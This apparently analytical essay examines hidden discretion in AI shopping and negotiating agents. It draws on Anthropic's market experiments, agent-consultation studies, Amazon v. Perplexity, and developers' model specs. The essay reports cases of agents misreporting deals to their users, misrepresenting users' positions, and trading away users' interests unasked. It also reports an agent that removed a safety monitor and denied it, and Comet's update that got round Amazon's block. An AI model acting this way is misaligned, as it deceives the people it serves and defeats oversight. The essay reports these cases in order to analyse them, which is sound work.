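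Participants also ranked the four bundles of things they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic takes the survey as a sign that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it, since the split would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. Some of the 11 may also have been right to rank the Haiku bundle higher. Someone whose Haiku agent found a book she wanted could sensibly prefer that bundle to one that saved her $5.

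Still, these participants had far more information than an ordinary user, who sees one result. With one result, the bicycle's owner would have learned that an agent had sold a broken bike for $38, which sounds fine. The $65 price is known only because Anthropic sold the same bike more than once.

Tougher instructions had little effect on the price either. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. It also didn't significantly change how likely an item was to sell or what buyers paid.

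The agents could follow instructions about style. An employee, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent that bought the folding bicycle for him haggled in character, wiping away tears and taking off its hat. A user who read that conversation could see that the agent had adopted the style he asked for, but he couldn't judge from that whether $65 was a good price.

Other research suggests that instructions can matter more than they did in *Project Deal*. The paper notes a conflict with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who had people write the prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the results in that experiment varied more than when people negotiated directly. A prompt people write themselves may carry more information than a request to be tough.

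### Skill or discretion?

A difference in price may not seem like a matter of discretion. The owner of the bicycle wanted as much money as she could get, and Haiku got her less. On this view, the experiment compared a good haggler with a mediocre one.

That probably explains much of the gap. Nothing suggests that Haiku was pursuing an aim of its own, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms α may have been close to 1 for both models. But the difference in skill could affect the price only because the instructions left the price open. If the owner had said "sell it for $65 or keep it", the models might have differed in whether they found a buyer, but not in what the buyer paid.

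The right time to concede also depends on the seller. Suppose a buyer offers $50 for the bicycle, and the agent thinks holding out has a 70% chance of getting $65 and a 30% chance of ending in no sale. If the owner would otherwise throw the bike away, holding out is worth $45.50 on average, so she should take the $50. If she would still get $40 worth of use from it, holding out is worth $57.50, so she should refuse. Even an agent that is excellent at haggling can get this wrong, because it doesn't know what the bike is worth to her. The man who didn't want to seem like a haggler might have preferred to accept the $50 in either case.

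The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much information agents have about the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly. Reruns with different models and instructions again showed that the model made more difference than the instructions.

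Some of the more cooperative agents in that market deliberately accepted books that their users liked less so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Many people would approve of colleagues doing this, but unless the users had asked for it, the agents were deciding how much of their users' interests to give up for other people. A human legal agent would need permission to do that.

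### Taking the first offer

Deciding when to accept an offer can matter as much as haggling. In the ruby sale, the Opus agent benefited because several buyers bid against each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, tested the reverse case, in which several businesses compete for one customer. It simulated markets of 33 customers and 99 businesses, and of 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer had an AI agent that ordered Mexican food or hired a contractor, and each business had an agent that answered questions and proposed a price.

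The researchers calculated how much a customer gained from a purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where V is what she would pay to have her request met in full, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price of what she wanted. A customer who wants an $11 plate of flautas and live music would therefore gain $10 by paying $12 at a restaurant that has both, and $13 by paying $9. If the restaurant has no music, she loses whatever she paid.

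Agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first one every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, picked the first contractor to respond 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The stronger models hardly favored businesses at the top of the search results, so answering quickly mattered much more than ranking high.

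An agent that takes the first offer can't know whether a later one would be better. Bansal and colleagues found signs that accepting offers too quickly hurt customers. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 4.3% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. The researchers suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer from one of them, though they didn't test this explanation separately. A customer would see an order for flautas at $12 without learning that a $9 offer arrived a minute later.

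Newer studies have found that first offers still influence AI agents. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that in negotiations between frontier models, the final price still depended strongly on the first proposal. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a trading market affected even the opposing side's opening offers, which did not need to match or beat it. Both studies measured effects on prices, not whether an agent waits for a second offer. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for the first-proposal effect, because an agent that takes whatever comes first reveals little about what it prefers. None of these studies reran the Magentic marketplace, so newer models may be more likely to wait for a second offer than the 2025 models were.

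### What checking back would change

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is considering how often a negotiating agent should consult its user. It has asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still reaching a fair outcome. It has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it has to follow, much as a broker's customer must authorize discretion in writing.

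Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested the effect of consulting the user. They ran 11,200 negotiations over things like used cars and service contracts, using eight models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some, the agent worked alone from a full description of what its user wanted. In others, it had to learn this from a simulated user, could consult them throughout, and needed their approval for the final deal.

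Agents with a user to consult got 13.7% more on average than agents without one. When the user gave real answers only in the opening conversation, the gain was 7%, so a good briefing at the start helps but doesn't replace later questions. When she answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", she got no better a deal than a user who wasn't there. The gains were largest in simple bargaining over a price or a sum of money, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant gain overall.

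Consultation also gave agents a chance to mislead their users. In about 13% of negotiations with a user, the agent misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side more often when they could consult them. One simulated user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Agents exaggerated in this way in 17% of negotiations with a user and 3% of those without one, although it did little to improve the deal.

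The users in these experiments couldn't read the conversation between the two agents, so they had to rely on their own agent's account. In one negotiation, an agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller would not go any lower, although the seller had never said so.

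## Amazon v. Perplexity and the AI agent as the user's tool

In *Project Deal*, everyone in the market had agreed to let AI agents trade there. Amazon, however, never gave permission for its site to be used by the shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity argued in its defence that the agent does only what users are entitled to do for themselves, and in August 2026 a US appeals court accepted much of this argument. The judges called the agent a tool of the person who uses it, but they didn't have to consider how it decides what to buy.

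### From a blocked browser to an appeals court

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. In an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a user could ask the Assistant to find the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper and then have it order the pack.

Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store in August 2025. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sent the same one as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it blocked the Assistant on 19 August and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the block. On 4 November Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law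 against hacking, and a similar California law.

Perplexity replied the same day with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity wrote that an AI assistant "has exactly the same permissions you have", serves only the user and acts only on her "specific request". But permissions only determine which purchases the assistant can make, and someone with an Amazon account can buy almost anything. "Specific request" doesn't describe an instruction like "order toilet paper", which leaves out the brand, pack size and price. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, promising to act solely for the user amounts to promising that α is 1.

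On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to keep the Assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon while the case continued. As Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, she accepted that the Assistant had the user's permission. But she held that Perplexity needed Amazon's as well. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had used Facebook members' accounts with their consent and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case reasoned that a bank could eject someone who brought a shotgun, even if a friend had lent him the key to a safe deposit box there.

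The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

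### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a user logs in to Amazon in Comet and types "order more toilet paper". Her browser requests a page of search results from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser on her computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. AI systems there work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as "open the third listing". The Assistant carries this out in the browser, which requests another page from Amazon. The cycle repeats until the order goes through.

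Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the user's password stays on her own computer, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, Mozilla and three other groups filed in support of Perplexity. But the brief also explains that Perplexity's servers receive the user's instructions, information about the page and sometimes her browsing history, and use these to determine "appropriate actions to effectuate the user's request". So if the page shows a 24-pack for $22, a sponsored 24-pack for $27 and a 12-pack for $9, Perplexity's systems choose which one the user's computer clicks on.

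### "A tool, not a person"

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers and that it had done so without authorization. Judge Chesney's decision depended on authorization. The Ninth Circuit ruled on access alone, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon's objection made the Assistant's visits unauthorized.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, following the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

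The judges cleared Perplexity because the user's browser made every request to Amazon. They held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Calling the Assistant a tool did not clear Perplexity, because a company also counts as a person under the statute and can use a tool to break in. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise concludes that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product.

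The judges also worried that if Perplexity was illegally accessing Amazon's computers, an ordinary user who told the Assistant to buy toilet paper might be guilty of helping. The CFAA is a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because that statute also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

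This is a sensible way to read a law against hacking, but it depends on technical details that have little to do with who makes the decisions. Wu observes that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' machines. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If that agent received the same request and picked the same pack for the same reasons, a court might find that its provider had accessed the store, even though the user had just as much say. An earlier Perplexity feature placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and for that feature the company would have had much more trouble arguing that only its users accessed the store.

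### Who chose the $27 pack?

The judges held only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and did not address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence). They also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

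The ruling doesn't address who chose the product when the request was vague. A user who types "order more toilet paper" and gets the $27 pack has accessed Amazon in the statute's sense, but she didn't necessarily choose that pack. The judges reasoned that the Assistant can't work wholly independently because "it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). They didn't need to work out how much each contributes, which varies with the request. Perplexity's systems make most of the decision in the toilet paper example, but a user who types "order the $22 pack" has made the main decision herself.

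In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case to one about Cablevision, which let customers record television on its machines. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But Cablevision's customers chose which programme to record, while a Comet user may have chosen only the kind of product.

Wu proposes that courts ask whose errand the AI agent was running, a test that comes closer to the question of discretion. Courts would presume that a provider shares the user's right to enter the store as long as its agent carries out her task. The provider would lose that protection if it used her session for its own purposes, such as copying prices for a database it plans to sell.

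An assistant's choices within the errand would mostly pass this test. Suppose Perplexity earned a commission on the $27 pack, which nothing in the case suggests, and the Assistant bought it for that reason. The user would still have received the toilet paper she asked for. A human legal agent who did this would have breached his duty of loyalty, but Amazon would struggle to prove that the Assistant had gone outside its errand, since the store never sees the user's instruction. Wu acknowledges this difficulty and would leave most differences between assistants to contract, consumer disclosure and competition law. That seems right for a hacking statute, but it means the statute won't help a shopper find out why she got the $27 pack.

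The ruling may also leave users more exposed to penalties from Amazon. In a footnote, the judges confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one who accesses the store, she is the one who breaks its rules by sending an AI agent. Amazon's terms allow it to close her account, though Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed anyone's for using the Assistant.

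### Amazon's objections

Amazon did question the quality of the Assistant's choices. Its lawyer, Moez Kaba, warned in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Comet "may not select the best price, delivery method, or recommendations". His one concrete example was that the Assistant didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery they were already expecting, which can get it to them sooner and reduce the number of shipments. This is a fair example of hidden discretion, because a user who saw only that her order had gone through would never learn of that option.

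But a user who shops without the Assistant is subject to Amazon's discretion instead. Amazon selects and orders the results, and it earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land. EFF's brief cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites, so the company does not oppose shopping agents in general.

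Amazon's arguments about openness and security are stronger. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Amazon compared AI agents to food-delivery apps that take orders for restaurants, and argued that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Security researchers had also found ways to trick Comet into giving away users' data. If a criminal takes control of an AI agent, a store that can't recognize the agent will have trouble limiting the damage. The Ninth Circuit didn't dismiss these concerns, but held that this statute was the wrong way to deal with them.

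However, identifying the Assistant to Amazon would not have made its choices any more visible to the user. Even if Comet had told Amazon on every page that software was doing the shopping, the user would have known no more about why it picked the $27 pack.

The two companies also disagreed about what kind of thing the Assistant is. In court, Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports Amazon's answer that the Assistant does far more than a traditional browser and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't settle the point, but Amazon was right that the comparison is weak. Choosing a product for a user usually takes judgment, whereas filling in an address she has already supplied doesn't.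 Perplexity's blog post had accused Amazon of denying people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", and people hire employees partly for their judgment, which the Safari comparison leaves out.

The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, supported Amazon. It argued that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected areas to a company that the owner has expressly told to stay out. This is a serious argument if the AI company is a separate visitor, like a man with a borrowed key. The judges avoided it by finding that Perplexity had never entered.

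On Perplexity's side, the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose journalists and researchers to prosecution for using automated tools to investigate online platforms, for example to test housing websites for discrimination. EFF made a similar point about price comparison services and screen readers for blind people. It also argued that most Amazon pages are public, so nobody needs Amazon's permission to read them. That argument supports comparing prices more than it supports placing orders from a customer's account. These are good reasons to keep a criminal law narrow, but they don't show that any particular tool chooses well for its user.

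### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Another American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), covers whether a purchase is binding when no human reviewed it. Every state except New York has adopted this 1999 model law. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. In their official comments, the drafters also call such an agent a "tool" and write that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results.

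So if the Assistant orders the $27 pack through Amazon's automated checkout, the user has probably made a valid contract, even if she never saw the price. Treating the Assistant as a tool helped Perplexity against Amazon's hacking claim, but here it would help Amazon hold the user to the purchase. This is reasonable from a seller's point of view, because Amazon can't tell whether the user gave detailed instructions or only four words, and it would be hard to do business with customers who could disown anything their software bought.

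Section 14 doesn't determine whether the Assistant interpreted the request sensibly, or whether Perplexity owes the user anything if it didn't. Section 10 lets people cancel if they make a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 100 packs instead of 10. They can do so only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they act promptly, and they haven't benefited from the goods. But the user who got the $27 pack made no such mistake. Amazon's checkout would also normally show the total before the order goes through, although only the Assistant might process it. The store's returns policy would probably help her more.

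The law's drafters were mainly thinking of simpler programs. A business might set its system to reorder a particular brand of paper whenever stock falls below 50 boxes. Those orders are easy to treat as the business's own decisions because it chose the rule. A Comet user hasn't chosen a rule for picking toilet paper and probably doesn't know what rule the Assistant follows. The comments anticipate that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to the courts to adapt.

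### When an intermediary plays an active role

European law tests more directly what an intermediary does with the options. In the EU, a company that hosts other people's material is generally not liable for illegal items it doesn't know about, as long as it removes them promptly once it learns of them. *Google France* (2010) concerned advertisers who had bought trademarks, including Louis Vuitton's, as search keywords. The EU's Court of Justice held that a host keeps this protection only if its role is "merely technical, automatic and passive", rather than an active one that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. Charging for advertisements and matching them to searches did not in themselves make Google's role active, but the court considered it relevant whether Google had helped write the advertisements or choose the keywords.

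In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court applied the test to a marketplace where some sellers had infringed L'Oréal's trademarks. eBay could store listings, set the terms of sale and take a fee without losing its protection. But if it helped to promote certain offers or optimize their presentation, it would lose protection for those offers. The Digital Services Act (2022) now contains the rules on hosts and keeps the idea of an active role.

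An assistant that ranks and selects products seems active by this standard, because it chooses the few offers the user sees, describes them in its own words and may buy one. Suppose it puts a counterfeit bottle of L'Oréal perfume first and adds "good value for an original". L'Oréal could argue that the developer's own system promoted the offer and that the user's request for perfume doesn't make the developer's role passive.

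The developer could answer that its system ranks products automatically. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the same court held that automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' preferences were not enough to show that YouTube knew about particular illegal videos. This defence would be more convincing for an assistant that only sorts sellers' listings than for one that writes its own sales pitch.

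Comet also probably doesn't count as a host when it shops on Amazon, because Amazon stores the listings, so Perplexity may have no host's protection to lose. Even a host that loses its protection is liable only if the claimant shows that it broke some other law, such as trademark law. And the active-role test concerns illegal material, so it protects L'Oréal better than it protects the shopper. If the assistant passes over a genuine $40 bottle and buys an identical one for $55, nobody has posted anything illegal, and the test gives the shopper no claim.

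## Developers' written rules for interpreting requests

Judges have written little about how an assistant should interpret a vague request, but the companies that train the models have written about it at length. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for its GPT models, and released the latest version on 29 October 2026. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Both companies train their models to follow these texts.

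### Discretion by design

OpenAI (2025) described its assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* set the more ambitious aim that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, likewise distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". They want Claude to use judgment as an experienced senior professional does, instead of working through a checklist.

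These rules openly give the model discretion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an assistant only carries out requests. But it is mostly discretion in Dworkin's weak sense, because the user's wishes remain the standard and the model can misjudge them.

The companies differ over how to limit this judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and concluded that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character. Askell and Carlsmith concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they mostly prefer judgment, partly because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw and because narrow training can have broad effects. If Claude learned to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed emotions, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come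 to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. Training it to ask before moving any email could conceivably have the same effect. But a user who relies on the model's judgment can't look up in advance what it will do.

### What the rules ask for

Both companies want the model to look past the literal words of a request. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what the person wants. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's interpretation. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with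 the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request. If it finds another bug while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point it out but needn't fix it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a threshold for when its model should ask a question. GPT should try to cover several readings of an ambiguous request, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user if it expects that they wouldn't endorse the request on reflection. In 2025, OpenAI's default was for the model to help straight away, state its assumptions and invite corrections afterwards, unless a wrong assumption would cause significant problems. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but to avoid sitting idle on long tasks. For example, Claude can send a question and carry on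 with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Stopping is most worthwhile just before a destructive action. These standards are closer to Goff's "it may well be right to ask" than to a calculation of whether a question's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

OpenAI also has a principle called "Control and communicate side effects". The October 2026 version moved it from the fixed top-level rules to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. GPT must treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. It must not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, if a user forbids it to delete her email, it can't set up a filter that deletes the email instead.

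OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants. GPT may tell a user that she could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will later think as a decision she has already made. Anthropic similarly lets Claude object to how a user wants a bug fixed, but then expects it to fix the bug the user's way.

OpenAI's rule is easy to apply to the angry email, because the user gave an instruction that the model would be overriding, but it is harder to apply to something she left out. An assistant that archives a newsletter because she would probably want that has treated a prediction as her decision, and it can't fill gaps in her instructions any other way. The rule makes sense for those gaps only if she can find out what the assistant chose and undo it.

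Both companies also have rules about disclosing departures from instructions. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the assistant was to say explicitly when it couldn't fulfil an instruction, and then try to follow the rest. OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Claude may decline part of a task without giving a reason, but it must not pretend that a watered-down result is a full one.

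These rules cover what the assistant failed or refused to do. They are less useful when it followed an instruction in one of several ways, which is when hidden discretion usually arises. One of OpenAI's newer rules may even encourage hidden discretion. As Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance on context, GPT should work in what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" when possible. This probably makes answers more pleasant, but users can't correct inferences they don't see.

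### "Clean up my inbox"

Suppose a user with 6,000 messages in her inbox gives an assistant access and types "clean up my inbox". She might want old newsletters out of the way so she can see her other mail. Or her mailbox might be nearly full, in which case archiving wouldn't help, because archived messages usually still take up space.

OpenAI's 2025 version used a similar request, "clean up my desktop", to illustrate how an assistant could misunderstand a task and delete all the user's files. The table below applies both companies' general rules to the inbox request. The answers are inferences, not rulings by either company.

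| Step | Probable answer | OpenAI's reason | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the messages by sender and age | Permitted | Part of the request | Part of the request |
| Archive 4,000 old newsletters | Permitted, but tell her | Communicate side effects | Be honest about what it did |
| Keep recruiters' messages because she once mentioned a job search | Permitted | Use context, silently if possible | Infer unstated preferences |
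| Unsubscribe her from 60 mailing lists | Ask first | Effects outside the inbox | Reads the request too liberally |
| Delete the newsletters permanently | Ask first | Hard to reverse | Destructive |
| Reply to old messages from friends | Ask first | Hard to reverse | Reads the request too liberally |
| Pay an overdue bill it finds | Mention the bill, ask before paying | Check before acting on a new opportunity | Point out a further problem without necessarily fixing it |

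The two texts lead to much the same answers, although one relies more on rules and the other more on judgment. The user could also change some of the answers by giving different instructions. For example, if she typed "delete anything older than a year, and don't ask", she would already have approved the deletion.

Neither text clearly requires the assistant to mention why it kept the recruiters' messages. The duty to tell her about the newsletters is also vague. "I archived 4,000 newsletters" would be true, but she wouldn't learn from it that the assistant had counted her son's school bulletin as a newsletter. "I archived 4,000 messages from 212 mailing lists, including the school bulletin, and deleted nothing" would give her a chance to object. Adding that her mailbox is still 97% full would help even more, because she could then say whether she wanted to free up space.

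### Whose instructions count

An assistant may also have instructions that the user never sees. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules outrank the business's, which outrank the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, asking GPT to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

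OpenAI calls the businesses that build on its models "developers". Anthropic calls them "operators", and counts the user as one of Claude's three "principals", along with operators and Anthropic itself.

Suppose an email company builds an inbox cleaner on one of these models and privately instructs it never to archive the company's own promotions. The user who typed "clean up my inbox" didn't mention promotions, so nothing she wrote conflicts with this instruction, and the model would probably follow it.

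OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may not know about a business's instructions and may have different goals from the business. It still gave businesses broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules would be less competitive. Competition can discourage restrictions that users notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss rival products. It is less effective when users don't recognize a restriction, as when a user finds 40 promotions still in her inbox and assumes that the assistant missed them.

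Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. Operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. These rules would probably also allow the email company's instruction, since keeping a few promotions hardly threatens anyone's basic interests. A human legal agent with the same arrangement would need the user's consent.

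Businesses may also be able to change what users learn. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the new Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change. The principle on communicating side effects is now one of these defaults. A business might therefore be able to switch off the report on archived newsletters before the user types a request, unless OpenAI's honesty rules prevent it.

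### Advertising and paid placement

Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives an example of how money could affect an assistant's choices. Layla has registered for a boxing class, and her assistant tells her she must buy equipment by Monday. It offers a few products that fit her budget and will arrive in time. She wonders whether they are good or just advertised, but she is in a hurry and the reviews look positive, so she buys.

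The list would look the same whether her assistant chose those products because they suited her or because their makers paid. Privacy International points out that Google and Meta make their money from advertising, and Amazon from market placement. It argues that users should know when corporate partnerships, recommender systems or paid promotions have shaped what an assistant presents, and should have easy access to alternatives.

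Layla is fictional, and Privacy International doesn't measure how often this happens. But the experiments with secretly sponsored e-books showed that a chatbot can promote sponsored products with little chance of detection.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to fill in details that a request leaves out, and commits to optimizing for users' benefit, not revenue. When it announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate, and not let them influence the answers. The following month, in *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, advertiser influence on its answers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for.

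Anthropic argued that advertising can affect how an assistant interprets a request. If a user mentions that she sleeps badly, an assistant that sells no advertising can explore possible causes such as stress or her habits, but one that depends on advertising has a further reason to treat her remark as a sales opportunity. Anthropic had a commercial interest in drawing this contrast with its rival, but the example is a good one because the remark doesn't specify whether she wants sympathy, medical information or a new mattress. A small bias towards mattresses would therefore be very hard to distinguish from an honest guess.

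Even if a rule keeps advertisers out of its answers, an assistant could still serve other commercial interests, such as by favouring its developer's services or searching fewer sites to save money. Layla couldn't check for any of this herself. Privacy International suggests that users ask AI firms whether the reasons for an assistant's recommendation are easy to understand, and whether everyone can audit how the assistant makes money from its users. The second question is more useful because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

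### How models behave in practice

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, the same words it used a year earlier. Constantin also notes that a week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, an early attempt to measure some of this behaviour, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six ways of supporting human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by taking action. GPT-4.1 wrote and screened the simulated requests, 500 for each behaviour. Another model, o3, scored each answer by starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list.

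| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
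| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above something like money | 41.6% |

Twelve of the 20 models scored below 10% on clarifying questions. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far higher than the rest, at 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score.

Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst at accepting unusual values, such as caring more about palindromic numbers than about money. They averaged 23.3% on these tests, compared with 56.2% for Meta's models, because they more often steered the user back towards the conventional benefit. On major life decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%. Across all the models, a typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

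The scores depend on contestable ideas about what helps people. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate, useful answer. But their test of clarifying questions rated asking above guessing or covering several possibilities. A model that followed OpenAI's 2025 default of helping first and stating its assumptions could therefore have scored badly. The test also doesn't distinguish stated assumptions from hidden ones, whereas Song and colleagues' later study of 18 models does.

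People also disagreed about what counts as support for agency. When 468 people assessed 900 of the answers, each person's scores agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. o3's scores agreed with the human average at 0.58, so using a model as the judge was probably not the main problem.

### A duty of loyalty

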